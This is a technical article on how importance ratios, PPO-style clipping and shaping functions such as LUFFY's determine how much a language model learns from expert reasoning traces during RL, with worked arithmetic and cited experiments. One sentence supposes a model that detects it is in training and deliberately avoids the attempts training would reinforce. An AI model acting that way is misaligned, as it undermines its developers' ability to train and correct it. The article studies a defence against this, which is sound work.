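# Importance weighting and clipping when language models are trained on other models' reasoning traces

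## Learning from one's own attempts and from another model's

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making high-scoring actions more likely. It is now a standard stage in building language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. The model writes many solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce solutions like those that passed. This can only strengthen what the model already produces at least occasionally. One remedy is to include solutions from a stronger model or a person alongside the model's own in the same update. Two calculations in this update, importance weighting and clipping, largely determine how much the model learns from the outside solutions, and researchers disagree about how to set them.

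### Policies, tokens and traces

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and everything written so far, and then samples one. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, and here the policy is the language model. A trace is a full written solution, including the reasoning. A rollout is a trace that the policy writes during training, and an expert trace is one written by a stronger model or a human.

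The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If the policy gives every token of a thousand-token trace a probability of 99%, the whole trace has a probability of about one in 23,000. This does no harm, because many other traces are just as good. A single improbable token is a problem, however, when a solution depends on it. If the policy gives that token a probability of 0.0001, it will produce the token about once in every ten thousand times it reaches that point, and a training run that makes eight attempts at each problem will hardly ever include it.

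### From a reward to an update

In mathematics the score can be very crude. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical rule, in which the reward is 1 if the trace contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reward verifiable because a program can check the answer. The whole trace, perhaps several thousand tokens long, gets a single number, and a lucky guess at the end of a bad argument gets the same reward as a proof.

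Training aims to raise the average reward. The parameters of the policy do not appear in the reward, only in the probabilities of the traces, so the derivative has to go through those probabilities. The survey by Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, sets out the standard step: the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. This turns the gradient into an average that one can estimate by sampling:

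∇J = average over rollouts y of R(y) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t, π is the policy and R(y) is the reward. To apply this formula, called the policy gradient, the trainer samples a rollout, finds the parameter change that would make each of its tokens more likely, scales that change by the reward, and takes a small step. The formula averages over traces generated by the policy itself, so learning this way is called on-policy. Learning from traces generated by another source is off-policy, and the formula does not hold there without modification.

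With rewards of 1 and 0, this version reinforces successes, but failures contribute nothing to the gradient. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, which also reduces noise. Any baseline that does not depend on the particular rollout leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities at each position sum to one and so the terms it adds cancel on average. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a trace did than expected on that problem.

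Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, estimates the baseline with a second neural network, and it is the source of the clipped objective, which lets training reuse a batch of rollouts for several steps while removing the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one go. The second network is expensive, often about as large as the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, got rid of it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy answers the same problem many times (64 in their experiments), and the average score of the group serves as the baseline:

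advantage of trace i = (Rᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token in the trace receives this same number. GRPO has no opinion about which line of a solution was the good one.

Liu and colleagues argue against dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That deviation is small when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. Many later experiments follow this approach, which leaves the advantage as the reward minus the group mean.

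### When every attempt fails

If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all eight are wrong, the mean and every advantage are 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change this, because it gives 0/0, which implementations turn into zero. The same thing happens when all eight are correct, though it matters less in that case.

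Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and the group has G rollouts, the chance of silence is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, a group of eight attempts gives no gradient about 66% of the time. At one success in a hundred, this rises to 92%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems give no gradient. Larger groups reduce this share, but it is still 17% with 64 attempts, and no group size helps when the true success rate is zero. The Big-Math figures include problems the model has already mastered as well as those it fails, so they overstate how much a stronger teacher could add.

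A group with both successes and failures may still give only a weak signal. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), Beliaev points out that when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the total positive advantage in a group scales with p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. This total peaks when half the attempts succeed. In a group of eight, four successes have a combined advantage of 2, while a single success has an advantage of 0.875.

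In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a widely used set of training problems and got a correct answer on fewer than half of them, even with 32 attempts at each. This is partly because they limited attempts to 16,000 tokens, and they note that cutting long solutions short makes problems look harder than they are. For their own hard set they allowed 32,000 tokens, and many problems still remained unsolved. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that across training checkpoints, the share of problems with no correct attempt correlates strongly with lower performance (r = −0.86). But a weaker model would both fail more problems completely and score worse, so the correlation alone cannot establish that training on those problems causes the lower performance.

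Qu and colleagues tried to make the policy explore more by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading the next-token probabilities more widely. The share of hard problems without a single success stayed close to that of plain RL, while entropy grew out of control. They also mixed in easier problems, hoping that skills would carry over. Training sped up at first but levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone had achieved. Both results come from one model on mathematics, but they fit the expectation that extra randomness rarely produces a long chain of specific steps.

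### Adding one expert trace to the group

If the policy cannot find a correct solution, someone can hand it one. The plainest way is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of every token of a given trace:

∇J(SFT) = average over expert traces y of Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The gradient of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the policy gradient with the reward replaced by 1 and the rollouts replaced by expert traces. Shao and colleagues use this resemblance to describe both methods in one scheme, which defines a training method by its source of traces and the coefficient on each token's gradient. In SFT that coefficient is always 1, even when the policy can already solve the problem, and the calculation never includes the policy's own mistakes.

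Mixed-policy training keeps the GRPO update and adds the expert trace to the group. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) used seven rollouts and one trace from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to match the group size of their comparison run with eight rollouts. They discarded traces that were too long or had wrong answers, which cut the number of problems from 94,000 to 45,000. The expert's reward is therefore always 1, and the advantages in a group depend only on the rewards of the seven rollouts. They also left out the division by the standard deviation.

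If all seven rollouts fail, the expert trace is the only success in the group of eight, so the mean reward is 1/8. The expert trace gets an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and each rollout gets 0 − 0.125 = −0.125. Without the expert trace, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute no gradient. With it, the update strongly favors the expert's solution and slightly discourages each failed attempt.

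| Correct rollouts (of 7) | Group mean | Expert trace | Each correct rollout | Each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 | – | −0.125 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When k of the policy's seven rollouts are correct, the expert trace's advantage is (7 − k)/8, so its guidance fades as the model improves, without a hand-designed schedule. When all seven are correct, the expert trace has no effect, even if its solution is more elegant than any of the policy's.

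Yan and colleagues describe the policy's own rollouts as taking precedence once they succeed. A correct rollout always has the same advantage as the expert trace, since both receive a reward of 1, so the rollouts take precedence only by outnumbering it. As the table shows, the expert trace supplies all of the group's positive advantage when no rollout succeeds, but one seventh of it when six do.

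### Reasons for going outside

The most direct reason to train on another model's traces is that some problems are too hard for a model to learn from its own attempts alone. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a difficult set of problems. The training reward collapsed to zero when the model used only its own rollouts, but rose steadily when it also had guidance from another model's traces. Reward on the training problems is limited evidence, but the guided version of the same model also scored 3.6 points higher on average across their mathematics benchmarks.

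Another reason to use outside traces is to teach a model behaviour it lacks. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models of similar size identical RL training on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen fairly often checked its results and abandoned failing approaches, while Llama seldom did either. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on another model's examples of this behaviour and repeated the RL, after which Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones if they showed the behaviour, but meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at roughly 30 to 35%. Because the examples were used before RL rather than during it, the experiment is stronger evidence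 for using outside traces in general than for mixing them into the group.

Researchers disagree about whether RL on a model's own attempts teaches it anything new or mostly brings out abilities it already had. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base for DeepSeek's first well-known RL-trained reasoner, already wrote "wait" and "aha" and re-checked its work before any RL. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much of RL's benefit comes from a small share of tokens. RL had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 competition problems. The researchers had the original model write the solutions, and substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. The margin of error is wide (77% to 109%), and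 each substituted token also changes what the original model writes afterwards; its solutions nearly doubled in length. Still, if a few token choices account for most of the benefit of RL, it may be that only a handful of the thousands of tokens in an expert trace matter.

A third motive for training on expert traces comes from AI safety. A model that detected it was in training might avoid the attempts that training is meant to reinforce. Expert traces do not depend on the model's own exploration.

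All of these motives depend on the policy learning from the trace once it is in the group, which the advantage does not guarantee. An advantage of 0.875 applies to every token of the expert trace, but the policy gradient is derived for tokens sampled from the policy, and these came from the expert. The textbook correction multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the model that produced it. For a step that the policy would take only once in ten thousand times, that ratio can be close to zero, even though the step may be the whole reason for bringing in an expert. This raises the question of when the policy learns from an expert trace and when it stays almost unchanged.

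## How ratios and clipping treat tokens the model finds unlikely

The importance ratio comes from importance sampling, a general method in statistics for computing an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. Let π be the distribution of interest, μ the one that supplies the samples, and f any quantity to average. Multiplying and dividing by μ gives

Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) × [π(y) ÷ μ(y)] × f(y)

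where both sums run over every possible outcome y. The right-hand side is an average under μ. One can therefore draw samples from μ, multiply each value of f by the ratio π(y)/μ(y), and take the mean. If μ produces an outcome 50% of the time and π produces it 5% of the time, each appearance counts for a tenth.

In the policy gradient, π is the policy, μ is the behaviour policy (whatever produced the trace), and f is the reward times the gradient of the trace's log-probability:

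∇J = average over traces y from μ of [π(y | x) ÷ μ(y | x)] × R(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

On average this equals the on-policy gradient, whoever wrote the traces, as long as μ gives some probability to everything the policy might write. No weight can make up for an outcome that never appears in the sample. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) notes this limit for its own method, which samples from a restricted set of tokens. Its correction is exact within that set but recovers nothing outside it. A dataset with one expert solution per problem is limited in the same way.

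### The exact correction and its awkward consequence

Suppose the expert writes a certain correct solution half the time, and the policy writes it once in a million attempts. If the policy learns from its own attempts, the solution contributes, on average, one millionth of its gradient per attempt. If the policy learns from the expert's traces instead, the solution makes up half of them, each time with a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.5, or two millionths, so its average contribution per trace is still one millionth of its gradient. The correction is meant to produce this match, so using the expert's traces does not increase the solution's average contribution.

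Weighting the expert traces makes the policy's updates less noisy but leaves their average unchanged. A policy learning from its own attempts would usually go hundreds of thousands of attempts without seeing the solution, then receive one full-sized update toward it. With weighted expert traces, it receives a tiny update every second time. This gives a more precise estimate of what the policy would learn by itself, but it doesn't help the policy learn what its own attempts leave out.

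The tiny gradient is correct. The gradient measures how fast the average reward rises as the parameters change, and doubling a one-in-a-million chance of success raises the average reward by only one millionth. The average reward is therefore almost flat around a policy that almost never succeeds. For the policy to learn the expert's solution in a reasonable time, the weight must be larger than the exact one, which makes it biased. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, gives every expert token a coefficient of 1.

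Convergence does not guarantee that the model learns the expert's solution. Yan and colleagues prove that ratio-weighted updates approach a stationary point, where the gradient vanishes, provided the weights stay between two positive bounds. But the gradient from the expert's solution is already close to zero when the policy almost never writes that solution.

Researchers were combining outside examples with importance weights well before language models. In *Guided Policy Search*, Levine and Koltun (2013) trained neural-network controllers that tended to get stuck in poor solutions when they learned only from their own samples. A separate trajectory optimiser generated better examples, and the policy search used these through a regularised form of importance sampling.

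### One weight per trace or one per token

The ratio for a whole trace, like the trace's probability, is a product with one factor per token, which makes it impractical for long traces. Suppose the policy gives each token in a 4,000-token trace, on (geometric) average, 0.8 times the probability that the expert gave it. The disagreement on each token is mild, but the weight of the trace is 0.8 to the power 4,000, or about 10⁻³⁸⁸. A computer using double-precision arithmetic would store this weight as zero, because the smallest positive number it can represent is about 10⁻³²⁴.

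Importance weights average 1 over samples from the behaviour policy. If nearly all of them are close to zero, a few must be very large, so the estimate depends on traces that are rarely sampled. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of a T-token trace's weight as (1 + v)ᵀ − 1 when the token ratios are independent and each has variance v. With v = 0.01, the variance is 1.7 for 100 tokens and about 10¹⁷ for 4,000.

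The same paper offers a partial remedy, which is to weight the gradient at each token by the product of the ratios only up to that token. The correction is still exact because the gradient there depends only on the text so far. The later ratios average to 1, so including them only adds noise. Leaving them out is sensible for a model's own recent rollouts, which Zhang, Ye and colleagues use to test the method. But for the expert trace above, the product is still about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ at the halfway point.

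PPO and GRPO avoid products altogether and weight each token by its own ratio:

average over traces y from μ of Σₜ [π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ÷ μ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)] × A × ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where A is the advantage. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains what this does and does not correct. It corrects the choice of the next token at each point in the stored text, but the text leading up to that point still comes from the behaviour policy. At token 2,000 of an expert trace, the ratio reflects how likely the policy would be to write that token if it had got there. It leaves out the fact that the policy would almost never have got there.

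This hardly matters when the two policies are nearly the same. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the whole-trace one, because if each ratio is 1 + δ with δ small, their product is roughly 1 plus the sum of the δs. The δs can be small enough when the traces come from a copy of the policy from a few updates ago, but not when they come from an expert. In the example, each δ is −0.2 and the 4,000 δs sum to −800, so the approximation gives a weight of −799 when the true weight is practically zero.

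*FlashREINFORCE* also shows that the error is at most 2(Tε)² times the largest advantage, where T is the number of tokens and ε is the largest gap, at any position, between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of possible next tokens. With 4,000 tokens and ε = 0.00001, the factor 2(Tε)² is 0.0032, which is negligible. With ε = 0.01 it is 3,200, which makes the bound useless when rewards run from 0 to 1.

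Token-level ratios are therefore biased, and for expert traces the bias is huge but helpful. A typical token in the example gets a weight of 0.8 instead of 10⁻³⁸⁸, as if the policy could reach every point in the expert's solution unaided. This preserves the weight of tokens that are fairly likely under the policy given the preceding tokens, but a token that is unlikely even in that context still has a tiny ratio.

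### The push on a single token

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, so raising one token's logit makes that token more likely and all others less likely. Let p now stand for the policy's probability of the expert's token (not for the success rate on a problem, as before) and z for its logit. Then

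∂p/∂z = p(1 − p)  and  ∂ log p/∂z = 1 − p

SFT maximises log p, so it pushes the logit up with strength 1 − p. An objective weighted by a ratio maximises A × p/b, where b is the denominator, which the trainer holds fixed during the update. Its push is therefore A × p(1 − p)/b. Yan and colleagues derive this factor of p(1 − p) for mixed-policy training, as do Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, a paper on training medical language models with expert traces. With the advantage and the denominator both set to 1, the two pushes compare as follows:

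| Probability of the expert's token | Push under SFT | Push under a ratio weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

SFT pushes hardest on the tokens that the policy is least likely to write. A ratio weight pushes hardest on tokens with a probability of 0.5, and it pushes a token at 0.001 no harder than one at 0.999, which the policy already writes nearly every time. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient as a whole, so each token's share of the gradient matters more than the absolute size of its push. A token at 0.5 gets about 250 times the push of a token at 0.001 under the ratio weight, compared with about half the push under SFT.

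The difference compounds because a token that gets a weak push stays unlikely, so its next push is weak too. Suppose each step moves the logit by a tenth of the push and nothing else changes. SFT then raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 80 steps. With the ratio weight, this takes about 10,000 steps, half of them to get from 0.001 to 0.002.

An experiment by Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, fits this arithmetic. They mixed expert data into RL with and without the ratio weight and tracked the policy's entropy. Without the weight, entropy rose sharply, which they took as a sign that the expert's unfamiliar tokens were disrupting the policy's established patterns. With the weight, entropy collapsed compared with plain RL. They think the weight reinforces tokens that were already likely and neglects new ones. Entropy is an average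 over everything the policy writes, so these results do not directly show which tokens changed.

### Clipping against the old policy

The denominator b can be any of several quantities, and PPO's own choice is the old policy. While PPO takes its several steps on a batch of rollouts, it keeps a saved copy of the policy that wrote them, and r is a token's current probability divided by the saved copy's. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper by Schulman and colleagues that introduced the method, proposes to maximise

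min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where ε now sets the width of the band (0.2 in what follows) and clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) equals r inside the band and the nearest edge outside it. When the advantage is positive and r goes above 1.2, the objective stays flat at 1.2 × A, and its gradient is zero.

The simplest way to add an expert trace is to keep this rule and treat the trace as if the old policy had written it. For example, in a group where all seven rollouts failed, the expert trace has an advantage of 0.875. If one of its tokens has p = 0.001, the denominator is also 0.001, so r starts at exactly 1. The push on the logit is 0.875 × 0.999, or about 0.87, which is the SFT push times the advantage. Strictly speaking, this is no longer importance sampling, since the old policy did not write the trace, but because of that error the ratio does not shrink the push.

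The push ends once p passes 0.0012, because r is then above 1.2 and the gradient is zero. Under the same rule, a token that starts at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, a gain 500 times as large. In the next round of training, the unlikely token has probability 0.0012 under the saved copy, so its limit rises to 0.00144. If every round stops at its limit, the token's probability after n rounds is 0.001 × 1.2ⁿ, and it takes about 34 rounds to reach 0.5.

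In each of those 34 rounds, the same token comes up in the same context, and few training runs repeat a context that often. The main run of Yan and colleagues drew 64,000 expert traces from 45,000 problems, so each problem came up fewer than two times on average. That run did not use the old policy as the denominator for expert traces. If a run of that length did, a rare token would have to gain most of its probability from similar tokens in other traces. This is plausible for a habit that appears in many solutions, such as checking one's work, but less plausible for a trick that solves one problem.

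An update can also exceed the limit. At the start of a round, the current policy and the saved copy are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping cannot affect the first update, however large. If that update raises the token's logit by 1, its probability goes from 0.001 to about 0.0027, and r goes to 2.7. Clipping then prevents further pushes, but it does not pull the token back. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) says PPO's clipping aims to remove the high incentive for moving away from the old policy, which is weaker than forbidding the move. A trainer who takes only one step per batch never clips anything. Yan and colleagues split each batch into two updates, and Chen and colleagues into eight. The figure of 34 rounds therefore applies only if each round stops at the limit. Overshooting reduces the number of rounds, and steps too small to reach the limit increase it.

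A token's ratio can also leave the clipping range when no update targets that token, because all tokens share the same parameters and every update moves many logits. Suppose earlier updates in a round raise a token's logit by 0.2. The ratio becomes 1.02 if the token's probability started at 0.9, 1.10 if it started at 0.5, and 1.22 if it started at 0.001. Only the last exceeds the upper limit of 1.2. A token that starts above about 0.83 cannot reach that limit, because its probability cannot exceed 1.

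*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives that, for small updates, the variance of the ratio is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the token's probability. The ratios of unlikely tokens therefore vary the most, and clipping removes these tokens most often. The measured exponent was 1.90 ± 0.14, close to the predicted 2. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics, unlikely tokens had much larger gradients than likely ones as long as the policy stayed close to the copy that generated the rollouts. Once the policy had moved further away, clipping suppressed the unlikely tokens and the likely ones dominated. This evidence concerns the model's own rollouts. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) gives the same diagnosis for valuable but rare actions. Clipping should affect an expert trace more, because the trace contains tokens that the policy would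 hardly ever have sampled.

### Dividing by the teacher's probability, or by one

The textbook ratio divides by the probability that the expert, or teacher, gave the token. Where that number is missing, trainers commonly substitute 1. If the teacher gave the token a probability of 0.9, the three denominators compare as follows for p = 0.001 and an advantage of 0.875:

| Denominator | Ratio at the start | Push on the logit | Upper clip stops the gradient |
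|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy (0.001) | 1 | 0.87 | once p exceeds 0.0012 |
| Teacher (0.9) | 0.0011 | 0.00097 | never (p would have to exceed 1.08) |
| One | 0.001 | 0.00087 | never (p would have to exceed 1.2) |

With the teacher's probability as the denominator, clipping has no effect on this token, and the push is about a thousand times weaker than with the old policy's probability. The size of this reduction depends on both models. If the teacher had also given the token a low probability, such as 0.01, the ratio would be 0.1 and the push only ten times weaker. The push weakens most for tokens to which the teacher gave a high probability and the policy a low one.

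There are practical reasons for setting the teacher's probability to 1. Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its token probabilities, and a person's written solution has none. Two models may also split the same text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared position by position. Yan and colleagues use 1 partly for this reason and partly so that they can use existing collections of solutions without computing teacher probabilities. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also use 1, and describe this as treating the expert data as the ground-truth distribution, which amounts to assuming that the expert was certain of every token.

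Dividing by 1 treats the teacher as certain of every token, which no teacher is. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the resulting weight is never larger than the true token ratio. The two are almost equal where the teacher was nearly certain, but where the teacher gave its token a probability of 0.1, the weight is a tenth of the true ratio.

### What the minimum is for

PPO's objective is the smaller of a clipped term and an unclipped term. For expert traces, this determines whether an unlikely token gets a tiny gradient or none. With a denominator of 1, the earlier token with probability 0.001 has a ratio of 0.001, far below the clipping band, so the clipped term is 0.8 × A and the unclipped term is 0.001 × A. If the advantage A is positive, the unclipped term is smaller, so PPO uses it. This term rises with the token's probability p, so the token still gets a small gradient.

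Without the minimum, the objective would be the clipped term alone, which is 0.8 × A whether p is 0.001 or 0.7. Every expert token with a probability below 0.8 would get a gradient of exactly zero, no matter how many times it was repeated. The policy would learn only from tokens it already wrote more than 80% of the time.

In ordinary PPO, the minimum serves a different purpose. When updates to other tokens push the ratio of a token from a successful rollout below 0.8, the minimum preserves that token's gradient so that training can raise its probability again. Schulman and colleagues describe the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. It excludes changes in the ratio that would improve the objective beyond the band and includes those that make it worse.

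When the advantage is negative, clipping removes the gradient from tokens whose ratios fall below the band. Suppose an expert trace has a wrong answer and four of the seven rollouts are correct. The group mean is 0.5, so the expert trace has an advantage of −0.5. For a token with a ratio of 0.001, the unclipped term is −0.0005 and the clipped term is −0.4. The objective takes the smaller, −0.4, which does not change with p, so the gradient is zero. In general, clipping stops the gradient above the band when the advantage is positive and below it when the advantage is negative, as *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* sets out.

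Clipping with a denominator of 1 has a perverse effect on failed expert traces. A failed trace then discourages only the tokens to which the policy gives a probability above 80%, which will mostly be common words and routine algebra. If the expert made a mistake that the policy would rarely write, that mistake is not discouraged at all. Yan and colleagues call clipping with a denominator of 1 "imbalanced", presumably for this reason, and leave it out for expert traces. Without clipping, a mistake at p = 0.001 gets a downward push of about 0.0005, which is hardly different from zero. This problem did not arise in their experiments, because they had already discarded expert traces with wrong answers.

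With an old-policy denominator, training lowers the mistaken token's probability at full strength until p falls below 0.0008. But the policy wrote that token only once in a thousand times before the update, so its output changes little. Under all three denominators, a failed expert trace is a poor training signal for mistakes the policy already rarely makes.

### Shrinkage and clipping as separate faults

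Chen and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which the policy starts with almost no chance of writing what the expert wrote. They invented a drug called AHA-Medicine and trained on a single question, which asked for the most powerful medicine of 2026. The expert answers named the drug without saying it was fictitious. A policy scored 0.5 for repeating the claim and 1 for recognising it as fiction. Plain RL failed because no rollout mentioned the drug. Standard mixed-policy training included the expert answers throughout, but its score stayed near zero, while SFT followed by RL reached 0.5.

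Shrinkage would produce this result, but a single question about a made-up name is the most favourable test possible. Most tokens in a mathematical solution are ordinary, and a policy may reach the same answer in other ways. SFT followed by RL also differs from mixed-policy training in ways other than the weight on each token.

The same team's main experiments separate the two faults more directly. Their method divides by the old policy's probability or by 0.1, whichever is larger, so an unlikely token's probability can rise further before clipping stops it. Another factor cancels the shrinkage that this larger denominator causes. The full method scored 65.4 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. It scored 57.3 without the factor that cancels shrinkage, and 49.1 with the 0.1 floor removed, which leaves ordinary clipping against the old policy.

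The drops are good evidence that both corrections matter, at least within this method, but weaker evidence that they matter only because the policy otherwise ignores the expert's tokens. Plain RL with no expert traces scored 59.8, higher than either reduced version. If ignored tokens were the only problem, those versions should have scored about as well as plain RL, so something in them did harm. One possibility is that each expert trace replaced a rollout and, by raising the group mean, lowered the advantage of the remaining rollouts.

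The algebra shows that fixing a small weight can leave the clipping problem in place, and the reverse. When the denominator is 1, widening the clipping band does nothing for an unlikely token in a successful expert trace, because the upper clip was never active. The weight has to change, for instance through policy shaping, which replaces the ratio with a function that rises more steeply near zero. When the denominator is the old policy's probability, the weight starts at 1, but clipping stops the gradient once the token's probability passes the limit of 0.0012. A larger weight may carry the token further past that limit in the first update, but only a different clipping rule lets the gradient continue beyond it.

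## The case for amplifying unlikely expert tokens

If the policy gave every token of an expert trace a high probability, it could write that solution itself and would learn nothing from the trace. A trace is useful where the policy disagrees with the expert and so gives the expert's token a low probability. Plain ratio weights produce their largest updates on other tokens. The most direct remedy is to give unlikely tokens a larger weight.

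Yan and colleagues argue for amplifying unlikely expert tokens. They say that the policy "hacks" the objective of plain mixed-policy training by raising the probability of expert tokens that are already likely. This brings quick progress, but the policy learns little from unlikely tokens, which may reflect abilities it has yet to acquire. Shen and colleagues describe the problem in the same way. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*, add that new knowledge is often found in correct reasoning to which the model assigns low probability. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that unlikely tokens are valuable, since a token can also be unlikely because the expert phrases things differently.

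Keeping the plain ratio may be worse than leaving the expert out. Hou, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Memorization to Absorption*, a paper on teaching models new facts, that the failed rollouts in the group still get their full negative push. In a group where all seven rollouts fail, an expert token at 0.001 gets an upward push of 0.875 × 0.001, or about 0.0009, while a token at 0.5 in a failed rollout gets a downward push of 0.125 × 0.5, or about 0.06. The policy learns to avoid its own attempts but learns almost nothing from the expert's. Without the expert trace, the same group would have left the policy unchanged.

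### How LUFFY replaces the ratio

Yan and colleagues call their method LUFFY, for "Learning to reason Under oFF-policY guidance". It uses the mixed group described earlier, with seven rollouts and one DeepSeek-R1 trace. Because the denominator is 1 and there is no clipping, the ratio for an expert token is p, the policy's current probability of that token. LUFFY replaces p in the objective with a shaping function, f(p) = p/(p + 0.1).

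The function rises steeply at first and then flattens. Raising a token's probability from 0 to 0.1 lifts f from 0 to 0.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 lifts f only from 0.90 to 0.91. The policy therefore gains much more from raising the probability of unlikely tokens than from raising that of likely ones.

The push on the token's logit z follows from the chain rule. The slope of f is 0.1/(p + 0.1)², and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so

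push = A × 0.1 × p(1 − p) ÷ (p + 0.1)²

where A is the advantage. The factor after A is LUFFY's effective weight. If γ stands for the constant 0.1, the effective weight peaks at p = γ/(1 + 2γ), which is about 0.083. Its height there is 1/(4 + 4γ), or 0.227. The plain ratio's weight peaks at p = 0.5 with a height of 0.25, so shaping moves the peak a long way and barely changes its height.

| Probability of the expert's token | SFT | Plain ratio | LUFFY |
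|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0098 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.082 |
| 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.076 | 0.227 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

LUFFY strengthens updates on unlikely tokens and weakens them on likely ones. Its weight equals the unshaped weight at a probability of about 0.22 and is smaller above that. A token at 0.9 gets a tenth of the weight it would have without shaping. Most of a mathematical solution is ordinary words and routine algebra, so much of the expert trace probably loses influence. Shaping may help partly because less of each update goes to text the policy could already write.

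### The tenfold ceiling

Compared with the plain ratio, LUFFY multiplies a token's gradient by the slope of f, which is 10 at p = 0 and smaller everywhere else, so it can amplify an unlikely token's gradient by at most a factor of ten. For very small p the effective weight is about 10p, which still goes to zero as p does, while SFT's weight goes to 1.

Suppose again that each step moves the logit by a tenth of the push and nothing else changes. A token then rises from 0.001 to 0.5 in about 1,300 steps under LUFFY, compared with 80 under SFT and 10,000 under the plain ratio. Shaping makes a token about as easy to learn as one ten times as likely under the plain ratio. For example, a token that starts at 0.0001 takes about 10,000 steps under LUFFY, as many as one that starts at 0.001 takes under the plain ratio.

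This makes LUFFY useful for learning tokens the policy seldom writes, but of little use for those it practically never writes. Its effective weight exceeds 0.1 only for probabilities between about 0.013 and 0.39. A policy learning from its own attempts would also try tokens in that range fairly often when it reached the same point, but it would rarely produce a solution that needs twenty of them in a row. If LUFFY teaches new skills, it probably does so more by raising the probability of long sequences of moderately unlikely steps than by introducing steps the policy would never have taken.

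### Results on mathematics

In their main experiment, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics, on about 45,000 problems for 500 steps of 128 problems each. They tested the trained model on six sets of mathematics problems: the American competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, plus MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. For the three competitions, which have few problems, they averaged the results of 32 attempts at each problem.

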